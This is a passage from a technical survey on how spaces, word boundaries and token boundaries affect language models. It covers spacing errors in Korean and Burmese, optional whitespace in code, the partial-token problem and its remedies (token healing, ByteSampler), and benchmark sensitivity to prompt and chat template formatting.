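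Lee and Lee suggest that Korean tokenisers partly recover the lost boundaries before the text reaches the model. To support this, they compared the models' internal vectors for clean and damaged questions, using a score that divides the squared distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups. Deleted spaces scored 0.009 on average, while the four kinds of letter error scored between 0.052 and 0.164. The low score confirms that deleted spaces changed the models' internal state very little, but not that the tokeniser was responsible. The vectors came from layers 9, 10 or 18, depending on the model, so earlier layers could have recovered the boundaries instead. The questions with deleted spaces also had fewer edits, which would lower their score.

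The result may not carry over to English. Korean attaches grammatical particles to the ends of nouns, so a particle in the middle of a run-together string is a strong hint that a space belongs after it. Korean writers also misplace spaces often, so the models have probably seen many run-together strings in training. Lee and Lee did not test added spaces, which are also errors in Korean. *KoGEC* (2025), a paper on correcting Korean text, gives the example of 오징어 볶음 for 오징어볶음 ("stir-fried squid").

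Burmese writers can put spaces between phrases, largely as they choose. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) found that removing these spaces somewhat lowered a model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but more changed from right to wrong. The model had learned the task from text with spaces, so the unfamiliar format may have hurt accuracy more than the loss of any information in the spaces.

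Older systems depended much more on correct spacing. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) explains that early word-based text classifiers failed when someone removed all the spaces, because they treated the whole text as one unknown word. Korean chatbots had a related weakness because they first split each eojeol into its meaningful parts. *Integrated Eojeol Embedding for Erroneous Sentence Classification in Korean Chatbots* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes how spelling and spacing errors disrupted that step and everything after it.

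### What is a word boundary worth?

Another approach is to train models without word boundaries and see what they fail to learn. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues did this in *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?* (2022), using small recurrent networks, which read text one unit at a time. They trained the networks on 9 million words of transcribed speech. Some networks read whole words or subwords, and others read single characters or phonemes (speech sounds), with or without a symbol for the space.

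Three tests evaluated the networks. The word test measured how often a network gave a real word such as "brick" a higher probability than an invented one such as "blick". The grammar test made the same comparison between correct and incorrect sentences. Guessing would score 50% on either test. The meaning test measured the correlation between the similarity of two words' vectors and human ratings, which the table shows multiplied by 100.

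| Test | Best network with boundaries | Best network without | Character network with boundaries | Character network without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (%) | 93.80 | 93.67 | 93.80 | 93.67 |
| Grammar (%) | 66.68 | 61.31 | 63.02 | 60.62 |
| Meaning | 32.96 | 7.24 | 2.68 | 2.52 |

Nguyen and colleagues put the cost of missing boundaries at 2% for words, 14% for grammar and 28% for meaning. These figures compare the best networks of each kind, and they match the following formula:

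cost = (error without boundaries − error with boundaries) ÷ error without boundaries

For grammar, the error rates are 38.69% and 33.32%, and the difference of 5.37 points is 14% of the higher rate. For meaning, the error is the distance from a perfect score of 100, so the 28% corresponds to a fall in the correlation from 0.33 to 0.07, a loss of about four-fifths.

Word boundaries helped in this experiment mainly because they let networks read units larger than characters. The last two columns show that removing the space symbol from the same character network barely changed its scores on words and meaning and lowered its grammar score by 2.4 points. The best networks on grammar and meaning read whole words, which is only possible if something marks where words begin and end.

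Nguyen and colleagues ran a program that guessed word boundaries from the unspaced text alone. It found 68% of the true boundaries in the character version, and 83% of its guesses were right. Networks that used the resulting units reached 63.02% on grammar and 16.18 on meaning, about a third of the way from the best result without boundaries to the best result with them. On the word test, they did slightly worse than the plain character network.

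Gow-Smith, Phelps and colleagues (2024), in *Word Boundary Information Isn't Useful for Encoder Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained 35 encoders, BERT-type models that analyse text but do not write it, on English and Finnish. Some used BERT's usual WordPiece tokeniser with its ## marks, and others used a version without the marks, in which a piece has the same token wherever it occurs in a word. At the largest scale, about 370 million parameters, the models without marks scored 83.7 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and the standard models scored 83.1. Both scored 81.5 on finding names in text.

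At the three smaller scales, the English models without marks did 0.7 to 1.2 points worse on names, mainly because of one dataset full of unusual names from social media. They did better on tasks with complex words, as the new tokeniser more often split words at meaningful points. Gow-Smith and colleagues also tried restoring the boundary information as separate tokens, as extra vectors added to the input, or through an extra prediction task during training, but none of these helped consistently. Separate space tokens had already done badly on GLUE in *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (2022), perhaps partly because they make the input much longer.

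The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Gow-Smith and colleagues removed the space marks but still split the text at every space before looking for subwords, so no token crossed a word boundary. Their models could still tell "a part" from "apart" if the tokeniser produced two tokens for "a part" and one for "apart". Nguyen and colleagues' networks without boundaries lost both the marks and the splits. Together, the results suggest that the splits matter more than the marks. Gow-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model that generates text has to produce spaces, so it cannot do without space information altogether.

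Recovering word boundaries from letters alone is hard for a small model. In *Universal Word Segmentation*, Shao, Hardmeier and Nivre (2018) trained a recurrent network to find the words in many languages, with and without spaces, and they describe the differences in accuracy as huge. Without spaces, languages that normally use them were even harder to segment than Chinese with a similar amount of training data. Shao and colleagues attribute the advantage of Chinese to its large character set, in which each character gives more information about where words begin and end.

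Some newer byte-level models still rely on spaces. *SpaceByte* (Slagle, 2024) adds larger layers to a byte-level model and applies them only after certain bytes, such as spaces. With compute held fixed, this significantly improved the model's performance, to roughly that of models that use subword tokens. Deleting a space would remove one of the points where the model applies these larger layers.

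All of these experiments tested each model on the kind of text it was trained on. Deleting a space in a prompt is different because it gives a model trained on normal spacing an input it has seldom seen. The 28% degradation for recurrent networks is therefore not an estimate of the damage to a current model, and the good scores of encoders without marks do not show that a current model would be unaffected.

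### Longer gaps between words

Extra spaces between whole words barely affected the models in Tong and colleagues' control experiment, but they carry information in a plain-text table or form, where runs of spaces hold the columns in place. *Large Language Models Understand Layout* (2024) found that models answered questions about such documents 8 to 33% better with the layout than without it. The paper suggests that models learn to read these gaps from program code and configuration files, where indentation matters. Reducing every gap to one space before the text reaches the model can therefore remove information that the model would have used.

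### Optional spaces in code

Program code offers a cleaner test than prose because many of its spaces are optional. A compiler treats x+1 and x + 1 as the same three items, and an automatic test can check whether the model's answer still works. Li and colleagues wrote 18 rules that each add a space between particular symbols, such as two brackets or a dot and the name that follows it. None of the rules deletes a space. Two broader rules cover all operators, which here include brackets and dots. One adds a space between an operator and a name that follows it, and the other also adds a space between two consecutive operators.

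They applied each rule to 1,546 Java and Python tasks, in which nine models had to fix bugs, describe a program or translate it into the other language. (To score a description, they had the model write the program again from it.) The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling played no part. The main measure was the flip rate:

flip rate = answers that changed between right and wrong ÷ inputs that the rule changed

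The table gives each model's average flip rate for the spacing rules and its accuracy on the Java tasks before and after applying the broadest rule.

| Model | Flip rate (%) | Java, original (%) | Java, broadest rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 10.22 | 32.04 | 25.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.99 | 43.15 | 34.88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.51 | 57.24 | 56.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 7.07 | 33.59 | 34.11 |
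| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8.87 | 57.36 | 56.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 5.71 | 70.41 | 70.28 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.36 | 38.50 | 33.98 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.71 | 58.01 | 53.10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 6.26 | 57.36 | 56.33 |

On average, an added space flipped 8.29% of the answers between correct and incorrect. Most rules changed accuracy far less than that, because newly correct answers offset much of the loss. Under the broadest rule, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B had a net loss of one correct answer across its 774 Java tasks. The largest model in each family had the lowest flip rate except in the Qwen comparison of all naming changes, which involve no spaces. In the ".factorial" example, the model mistranslated the original program, calling a function "comb" in one place and "combin" in another, but translated the version with the extra space correctly.

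Changes in how the tokeniser splits names explain part of the effect, but not all of it. Li and colleagues compared inputs in which at least one name was split into different pieces with inputs in which every name kept the same pieces, ignoring spaces. For the three largest models, the flip rate was 7.1 to 11.9% in the first group and 5.1 to 7.2% in the second. Longer programs contain more names and receive more added spaces, which may account for some of this difference.

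Unfamiliar spacing is another possible cause, but rarity alone does not predict how much accuracy falls. In a search of public Java code on GitHub, "( )" was only 0.14% as common as "()", and adding that space lowered average Java accuracy by 1.09 points. A space between a closing bracket and a dot was rarer still, at 0.06% of the unspaced form, but adding it lowered accuracy by only 0.16 points.

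Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, tested the effect of removing whitespace from code. They gave ten models programs in C++, C#, Java and Python with the middle section missing, and a description of what each program should do. They removed every space, line break and indent that the language doesn't require. No model's score fell by more than 4.2 points in any language, and none of the drops was statistically significant. GPT-4o's score on Python rose from 66.4% to 71.5%. The compact programs used about a quarter fewer input tokens.

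These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, since Pan and colleagues measured net accuracy, not flips. The task description also gave the models information that the edits did not change. Deleting spaces is also less disruptive in code because the language requires a space or a symbol between two names, so they can never run together. In "int sum = a + b", one can remove the spaces around the equals and plus signs but must keep the one after "int". The words lose their leading-space tokens and some merge with punctuation, but none merges with another word.

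Removing only the optional spaces from code hurt Gemini 1.5 more than removing the line breaks and indents as well. In tests by Pan and colleagues, it scored 71.3% on C# with only the optional spaces removed, 76.4% with all three removed, and 77.4% on the original code. On Java it scored 63.7% with only the optional spaces removed and 67.9% in the other two conditions. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Pan and colleagues suspect that partly formatted code is rare in training data.

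Gemini 1.5 also had difficulty telling optional spaces from necessary ones in its own output. When prompted to delete all spacing that the syntax did not require, it turned "static bool HasCloseElements" into "staticboolHasCloseElements", which does not compile. Its score on C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

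## Why can one space at the end of a prompt or in its template change the answer?

When a program sends a prompt to a language model, it tokenises the prompt first, and the model then adds tokens one at a time. The end of the prompt is therefore always a token boundary. If the tokeniser had received the prompt and the continuation as a single text, it might not have put a boundary there:

encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) ≠ encode(prompt + continuation)

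When the two sides differ, the prompt ends partway through a token of the normal tokenisation. This can badly distort the model's predictions. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the partial token problem, and other papers call it the prompt boundary problem.

### A word without its last letter

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with Llama 3.2 1B, the prompt "natural language processin" and the continuation "g". The complete phrase ends in a single token, ␣processing. The prompt alone ends in two tokens, ␣process and in, so the model can complete the word only by adding g as a third.

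| Last tokens of the phrase | Probability of the whole sequence |
|---|---|
| ␣processing | 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ␣process, in, g | 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Both sequences spell the same text, but the model gives the first about 30 million times more probability. This ratio has two parts. After "natural language", the model gives `␣processing` a probability of 0.788 and `␣process` followed by `in` a probability of 0.0000135, about 58,000 times lower. After those two tokens, it gives `g` a probability of only 0.002, which accounts for the remaining factor of 500. Only this second part matters to someone who has already typed "processin", after which almost any reader would expect a "g".

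The model's training text went through the same tokeniser, which always encodes ␣processing as one token, so the sequence ␣process, in, g never appeared in training. The pair ␣process, in is therefore evidence that the next letter is not g.

### A space after the last word

A space at the end of a prompt has the same effect. In the toy vocabulary, the prompt "the␣" becomes [the, ␣], and the model can complete "the cat" only by adding cat instead of the usual ␣cat. The tokeniser never produces [the, ␣, cat], so a model trained on its output would give cat a very low probability.

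Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, measured the effect of a trailing space on GPT-2. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model gave the token `␣one` a probability of 0.98 and completed the prompt with "one-eyed man is king". When the prompt ended with a space, the token `one` had a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the most likely continuation began "ills of the world are seen".

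The tokeniser probably explains the word "ills". In GPT-2's training text, a separate ␣ token occurs mostly before another space, or before a word that the tokeniser's merges leave separate from its preceding space. "Ills" is probably such a word, so the sequence ␣, ills would have been normal in training.

Vieira and colleagues use the example to define the problem formally. The continuations "␣one" and "␣ills" both start with a space. Moving that space into the prompt should leave their relative probabilities unchanged, since it rules out neither, but in GPT-2 it reversed which was more likely.

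### How often words and tokens disagree

Nobody types "processin" and stops, and a trailing space is easy to remove. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for prompts that end at a natural point and still cut a token in two. They found them in three kinds of text:

- Chinese has no spaces between words, so a token can span several. 是一个 ("is a") is a single token, and a prompt that ends after 是 ("is") stops inside it.
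- German joins words into compounds. The tokeniser splits "Eigelb" ("egg yolk") into ␣E, igel and b, although the word consists of Ei ("egg") and gelb ("yellow").
- Program code often has several punctuation marks in a row. In Python's "def main():", the last three characters are one token, so a prompt that ends after the closing bracket stops inside it.

The misalignment rate is the share of word boundaries that fall inside a token. For code, Xu and colleagues used the position after each punctuation mark instead of word boundaries. They measured the rate on 1,000 Wikipedia entries for each of the two natural languages and 200 snippets for each of six programming languages.

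| Tokeniser | Chinese (%) | German (%) | Code, lowest to highest language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 52.5–68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 50.1–63.6 |
| Hunyuan | 24.9 | 37.2 | 51.3–66.3 |
| Llama 3 | 24.5 | 37.8 | 52.5–68.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 52.5–68.1 |
| Mistral NeMo | 18.1 | 5.5 | 51.0–65.7 |
| Gemma | 14.1 | 3.4 | 16.2–32.8 |

The number of Chinese tokens in a vocabulary does not predict the misalignment rate. Llama 3 has 4,301 and Hunyuan has 45,131, yet their rates are almost the same. Xu and colleagues say misalignment is lower in German than in Chinese because German also uses spaces. That holds for five of the tokenisers, but the rates for Llama 3 and Hunyuan are above a third, and the paper does not explain why.

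### Repeating a sentence

Xu and colleagues measured the damage with a task that had only one right answer. The prompt contained a sentence, an instruction to repeat it, and the start of the repetition, which the model had to complete. The start ended at a word boundary that fell inside a token. In the control condition, it ended slightly earlier, at the last token boundary before that point. The Chinese and German sentences came from a translation dataset, and the code came from 300 short Python exercises.

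| Model | Text | Prompt ends at a token boundary (%) | Prompt ends inside a token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Chinese | 93.92 | 15.36 |
| Hunyuan 4B | Chinese | 94.00 | 16.36 |
| Qwen3 32B | German | 89.45 | 16.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 88.39 | 27.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | German | 96.62 | 17.79 |
| Qwen3 32B | Code | 88.48 | 5.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 99.23 | 5.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Code | 99.56 | 3.95 |

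Across all models and texts, accuracy fell by 61 to 96 points. For Qwen3 32B in Chinese, the average log-probability of the correct next token fell by 7.49, which makes the token about 1,800 times less likely if the logarithms are natural. Typical errors were an extra space, a skipped character or a different word with the same meaning.

These figures apply only to prompts that end inside a token. In Chinese, 20% of word boundaries fall inside a Qwen 3 token, so if prompts stopped at random word boundaries, accuracy would fall by about 0.2 × 78.6, or 16 points, on average. Some of the errors, such as choosing a synonym, would be harmless in a task that doesn't require exact repetition. However, accuracy still fell by 31 to 71 points in a second experiment, where the models translated sentences or completed code from a description, tasks in which several continuations can be right.

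In the model families with several sizes, the drop was the same or greater in the larger models. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more thoroughly how the tokeniser splits text, and therefore gives g a lower probability after the tokens ␣process, in. The experiment covered open models, with up to 32 billion parameters in the main results, so it does not show whether the trend continues in the largest commercial systems.

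### Why most English prompts escape

Ordinary tokens cannot continue past a space, so an English prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space ends at a token boundary, as long as a space comes before the next word.

Chat systems avoid the problem by placing special marker tokens between the user's message and the model's answer, so the model starts a new text instead of continuing the user's last word. The markers don't help when a developer writes the beginning of the answer for the model, for example "Answer:" followed by a space.

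Xu and colleagues point out that tokens spanning several words could make the problem occur again in ordinary English, as do Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. If "by the way" is one token, a prompt that ends with "by the" stops partway through that token, even though both words are complete.

Tokens that span spaces can make models more accurate and efficient. SuperBPE, a tokeniser by Liu and colleagues, starts merging across spaces late in its training. In their best model, this began after 180,000 of the 200,000 vocabulary entries. SuperBPE encodes "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." in 7 tokens, while ordinary BPE uses 13. An 8-billion-parameter model using SuperBPE scored 4.0 points higher on average over 30 tasks than one trained with ordinary BPE and the same compute, and it needed 27% less compute to run.

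### Token healing

The simplest remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose it again. For the proverb with a trailing space, it works as follows:

1. The program tokenises the prompt, which ends in ␣the, ␣.
2. It removes the last token, ␣, and remembers the text it stood for.
3. The model predicts the next token, but the program allows only tokens that begin with the removed text, here a space. The most likely one is ␣one.
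4. The model continues normally and completes the proverb.

Removing one token is not always enough. GPT-2's tokeniser encodes "Hello, worl" as Hello, a comma, ␣wor and l. Token healing removes l and requires the next token to begin with l. The most likely such token after ␣wor is l again, which restores the original tokens, and GPT-2 then writes "worlwide". Token healing would have to remove two tokens for GPT-2 to produce ␣world, and there is no way to tell in advance how many to remove.

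### Exact sampling

The exact solution is to consider every token sequence whose text begins with the prompt and weight each by the probability the model gives it. Letting the model write texts from scratch and keeping only those that begin with the prompt's characters would give the correct distribution, but it would take far too long.

The toy vocabulary shows how to calculate the same result directly. Four tokens begin with a space, so any of them could follow "the" in a text that starts with "the␣". Suppose the model gives ␣cat a probability of 0.36 after "the", ␣at 0.02, ␣c 0.01 and a lone ␣ 0.01. These add up to 0.40, so the probability of ␣cat, given that a space comes next, is 0.36 ÷ 0.40, or 90%. Ordinary generation would have forced the lone ␣, which has only 2.5% of that total.

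For "Hello, worl", Vieira and colleagues calculated that the token sequence ending in ␣world has 98.2% of the probability and the one ending in ␣worldwide has 0.7%. The number of possible sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, because they include every non-canonical way of splitting it into tokens. Vieira and colleagues therefore also offer a faster approximation that keeps only the most probable sequences.

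Hayase and colleagues reduce the number by leaving out sequences that the tokeniser would never produce. Their program, ByteSampler, has four steps:

1. It builds a tree of the token sequences that spell the prompt, in which only the last token may extend beyond the prompt's end.
2. It removes every branch containing two neighbouring tokens that the tokeniser would have encoded differently. In BPE, a sequence is canonical if each neighbouring pair is, so the program never has to check longer stretches.
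3. It calculates the model's probability for each remaining sequence and picks one at random in proportion.
4. The model continues from there with ordinary tokens.

The tree stays small because BPE needs to look only a limited distance ahead, so all the sequences share the same tokens further back in the prompt. For passages of 100 characters, listing every possible spelling in tokens would have required the model to process about 10³⁰ tokens. With ByteSampler, it processed 24.24 on average, compared with 23.51 without it.

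ByteSampler can also generate a whole text one byte at a time. It groups the sequences by their next byte, adds up the probabilities in each group, and repeats the calculation after each byte. This is slower than normal generation, but repairing the end of a prompt requires the calculation only once.

Hayase and colleagues compared the methods on 100,000 documents in each language, cut off at random positions. OLMo 2 1B had to predict the next character in the English documents, and Qwen3 1.7B in the Chinese ones. "Extra tokens" is the average number of additional tokens the model had to process.

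| Method | English (%) | Extra tokens | Chinese (%) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.5 | 0 | 32.8 | 0 |
| Token healing (1 token back) | 71.6 | 0.43 | 49.2 | 1.82 |
| 2 tokens back | 76.3 | 0.53 | 49.6 | 2.98 |
| 4 tokens back | 75.4 | 1.08 | 49.0 | 5.30 |
| ByteSampler | 81.6 | 1.72 | 52.7 | 1.60 |

Going back four tokens worked slightly worse than going back two. Hayase and colleagues believe this is because the model often re-spells the removed text in unusual tokens. Every method scores lower on Chinese because a single Chinese character carries more information and is harder to predict. The English score without a remedy is low because most random cuts fall inside a word, where real prompts rarely end.

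Both remedies also worked on Xu and colleagues' natural prompts. With token healing, Qwen3 32B repeated 99.08% of the Chinese texts, 83.16% of the German texts and 94.09% of the code correctly. With ByteSampler, it reached 100% on all three, using roughly one extra run of the model per prompt. These scores are higher than in the control condition, where the prompt stopped at a token boundary, because ByteSampler also required the model to match the characters between that boundary and the end of the prompt.

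Both methods need the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which many commercial services do not provide, so Xu and colleagues address their advice to the companies that run the models. ByteSampler's shortcut also relies on a property of BPE that WordPiece and Unigram lack. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 tried to prevent the problem during training by randomly splitting some tokens made of several punctuation marks. Xu and colleagues note, however, that the developers published no experiment showing whether this helped.

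### Spaces in prompt templates

Benchmarks put each question in a template with labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", and often add a few solved examples. Whoever writes the template chooses where the spaces and line breaks go, and papers rarely report these choices.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) first measured the effect systematically in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied spaces, separators, capital letters and numbering on 53 tasks without changing any words, mainly with Llama 2 and Falcon models. The median difference between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. With GPT-3.5 and 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

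The format also affected which model scored higher. When Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time.

In two of their examples, the formats differ only in spaces. In one task, removing the space after "input::" and "output::" raised accuracy from 41.8% to 61.6%. In another, adding a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" raised it from 7.6% to 63.8%. The partial token problem could explain the first result, because the program left the answer field empty, so the prompt with the space after "output::" would have ended with a space. It cannot explain the second, where adding the space improved accuracy.

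Sclar and colleagues picked these examples because the differences were large. Among randomly chosen single changes to the format, 11% moved accuracy by five points or more when the program compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, and 24% did when it checked the text the model wrote. The scoring method therefore affects how sensitive a model appears to be.

### The space before the answer letter

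In a typical multiple-choice test, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the program picks whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next token. The space between the colon and the letter can be part of either the prompt or the answer token. If the prompt ends with "Answer:␣", the program compares A, B, C and D. If it ends with "Answer:", the program compares ␣A, ␣B, ␣C and ␣D. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, D and ␣D are separate tokens, numbered 35 and 423.

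*Mind the Gap* (2025) found both conventions in published work, and even within a single evaluation tool. One argument for the bare tokens is that they exactly match the options in the prompt, where each letter starts a line. An argument in favour of ␣D is that the tokeniser would encode "Answer: D" with it, so the model has mostly seen that form in this position.

On MMLU, all 15 models in the study scored higher with the second convention, where the space is part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 2.46 points and averaged about one, and 13 of them were statistically significant. The table shows the two leading models and the two with the largest gains.

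| Model | Space in the prompt (%) | Space in the answer token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 |

The change moved Qwen 2.5 72B from second place to first. The effect was sometimes larger on other benchmarks, and the largest gain was the same model's 11.7 points. The paper's text reports this gain on HellaSwag, but its full results show it on TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 63.3% to 75.0%.

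A variant with numbered options gives good evidence that the tokens caused the difference. Llama 3.1 encodes "␣1" as two tokens, ␣ and 1, so both conventions produce the same input and answer tokens, and both scored 62.21%. With lettered options, the advantage remained when the prompt included five solved examples (63.90% against 65.78%). When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the advantage shrank to half a percentage point and was no longer significant.

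The space also affected calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. The study measured this with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For Gemma 3 4B, the error fell from 7.40 to 1.74 points when the space was part of the answer token. Most other models also improved, but the error for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rose from 3.91 to 4.87.

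A loss of one point is small compared with the effect on the proverb, where the right word became about two million times less likely. The scoring method probably explains the difference. A trailing space makes all four bare letters less likely, but the program compares them only with one another, so their ranking mostly stays the same.

A model that has to write the letter itself has no such protection. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested small models this way, counting an answer only if it matched exactly. When the spacing was disturbed, chiefly by a space after "Answer:", Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 62.08% to 34.31%, and Gemma 3 1B's fell from 42.99% to zero. Llama recovered to 56.09% when the program penalised every token that was not a permitted answer and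 the prompt listed the permitted ones. The models evidently still had much of the knowledge they needed. But the paper describes the disturbance only loosely, so the trailing space may not account for the whole loss.

### The character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 separators, including the line break, the comma, "#" and "?". The table gives the best and worst accuracy on MMLU.

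| Model | Best (%) | Worst (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.99 | 33.68 | 18.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.02 | 41.53 | 23.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.16 | 30.79 | 29.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.23 | 64.18 | 16.05 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59 | 32.97 | 45.63 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the models they ranked in first place by choosing the separator. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to this choice. Llama 3.1 70B's scores had a slightly smaller spread than the 8B model's on MMLU, but a larger one on commonsense questions (40 points against 29).

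These spreads show the worst case out of 30 attempts, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a typical choice. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so its score of 33% with "?" was unusually low.

Most of the 30 characters are punctuation marks, but another of their tests compared a space with a line break. The models had to sort bank customers' questions into categories with meaningless names, so they could learn the categories only from the examples. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied between about 20% and 80%, depending on which character separated the examples. In a task where the model had to look up a word in a list, its attention to the right entry was 25% higher with a line break than with a space.

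This effect differs from the partial token problem. Unlike a space, a line break shows where one example ends and the next begins, so a prompt with only spaces between examples would be harder for a person to read as well. A further result supports this explanation: Llama 3.1 8B's average score on commonsense questions rose from 29.9% to 57.8% when the prompt stated which character separated the examples.

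### How much comes from the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring methods exaggerate sensitivity to templates. The study tested seven models with 12 templates that differed in wording and answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% when the scoring program compared the probabilities Gemma gave to the possible answers. When a second language model read Gemma's written answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

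The ranking of the models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models in the same order. For four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human graders mostly agreed with the judge.

The study gives reason to doubt that every large spread reflects a failure of understanding. However, it did not vary spaces on their own, so we don't know how much separators would still matter if a judge graded the answers. A judge also doesn't help when another program has to read the output. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a more recent paper on reducing prompt sensitivity, still treats it as well documented.

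### Whitespace in chat templates

Deployed chat models depend on templates too. A chat template is a small program that joins the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers into one text, with markers and line breaks between them. If it differs from the template used in training, the model receives text in a format it has not learned. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing line break or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model after deployment.

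*Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes such a case in a small model that can call external tools. If a developer supplies instructions, the template adds two line breaks after them. Otherwise, it inserts the model's default instructions with no line breaks. Supplying the default instructions by hand therefore produced the same prompt with two extra line breaks, which were enough to break the model's output. The remedy was to leave the instructions out and let the template insert them.

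Users of the same model reported a separate fault in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. In about a quarter of its tool calls, the model wrote a space after the opening tag, and llama.cpp did not recognise those calls because it looked for the exact tag.

Laguna's developers automatically check for such mismatches during training. After each step of a conversation, their program rebuilds the whole text with the deployment template and stops if the result differs by even one character from the text the model received.

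## Can a model read the same text when its token boundaries move?

A program that sends token IDs directly to a model can move a token boundary without changing the text. The model then receives combinations of tokens that were absent from its training data, as it does after a spacing error, but no extra space suggests that a word has ended. Experiments of this kind therefore measure the effect of token boundaries alone.

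Token boundaries can also move as a side effect of ordinary engineering. Developers sometimes trim a model's vocabulary or replace its tokeniser after training, to save computing time or support another language, and the model then receives familiar text as unfamiliar tokens. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) give this as one reason to study the problem.

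### Three ways to split a word

Most studies compare the canonical tokens with two alternatives, a random split and a split into single characters. The table shows all three for a word from the toy vocabulary and for "unbelievable".

| Tokenisation | ␣cat | unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | ␣cat | unbelievable |
| Random (one example) | ␣c, at | un, bel, ievable |
| Character-level | ␣, c, a, t | u, n, b, e, l, i, e, v, a, b, l, e |

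A fair random split gives every possible spelling of a word the same probability. The toy vocabulary can spell ␣cat in six ways. Three begin with the token ␣, two begin with ␣c, and one is the single token ␣cat. Choosing among these three first tokens with equal probability would leave the word whole a third of the time. *Broken Tokens?* instead weights them 3 : 2 : 1, so each spelling has a probability of one sixth.

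There are far more ways to split a long word into many short tokens than into a few long ones, so a uniformly random tokenisation changes the input heavily. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) found that random tokenisation multiplied the number of tokens in their prompts by 3.62 on average. Ordinary English tokens average fewer than five characters, so this is close to one token per character.

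### How much accuracy is left?

*Broken Tokens?* tests three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. Its main measure is the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps with the new tokens.

| Model | Random, all tasks (%) | Letters, all tasks (%) | Letters, multiple choice (%) | Letters, short answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
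| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 | 59.2 | 65.4 |

These figures are surprisingly high for input that the models had never seen, but they overstate how well the weaker models did, because guessing also earns points. When the text was split into single-letter tokens, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% on the harder of two sets of science questions. That counts as keeping 42% of its accuracy, but guessing among the four options would score 25%.

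The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Qwen 2.5 lost nothing on DROP, a set of questions about a given passage, when it received the text as individual letters. On Winograd, where the model has to decide which of two things a pronoun refers to, its score fell from 72.4% to 45.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers varied how finely they split the text by randomly skipping some of the tokeniser's merges, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Finer splits, which produce longer token sequences, lowered the models' accuracy more on average.

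All three models kept more accuracy on short-answer tasks than on multiple choice. The researchers suggest that this is because the models write in canonical tokens even after a non-canonical prompt, so a longer answer gives them more canonical text to continue from. When the answer is a single letter, the model has no earlier output to continue from.

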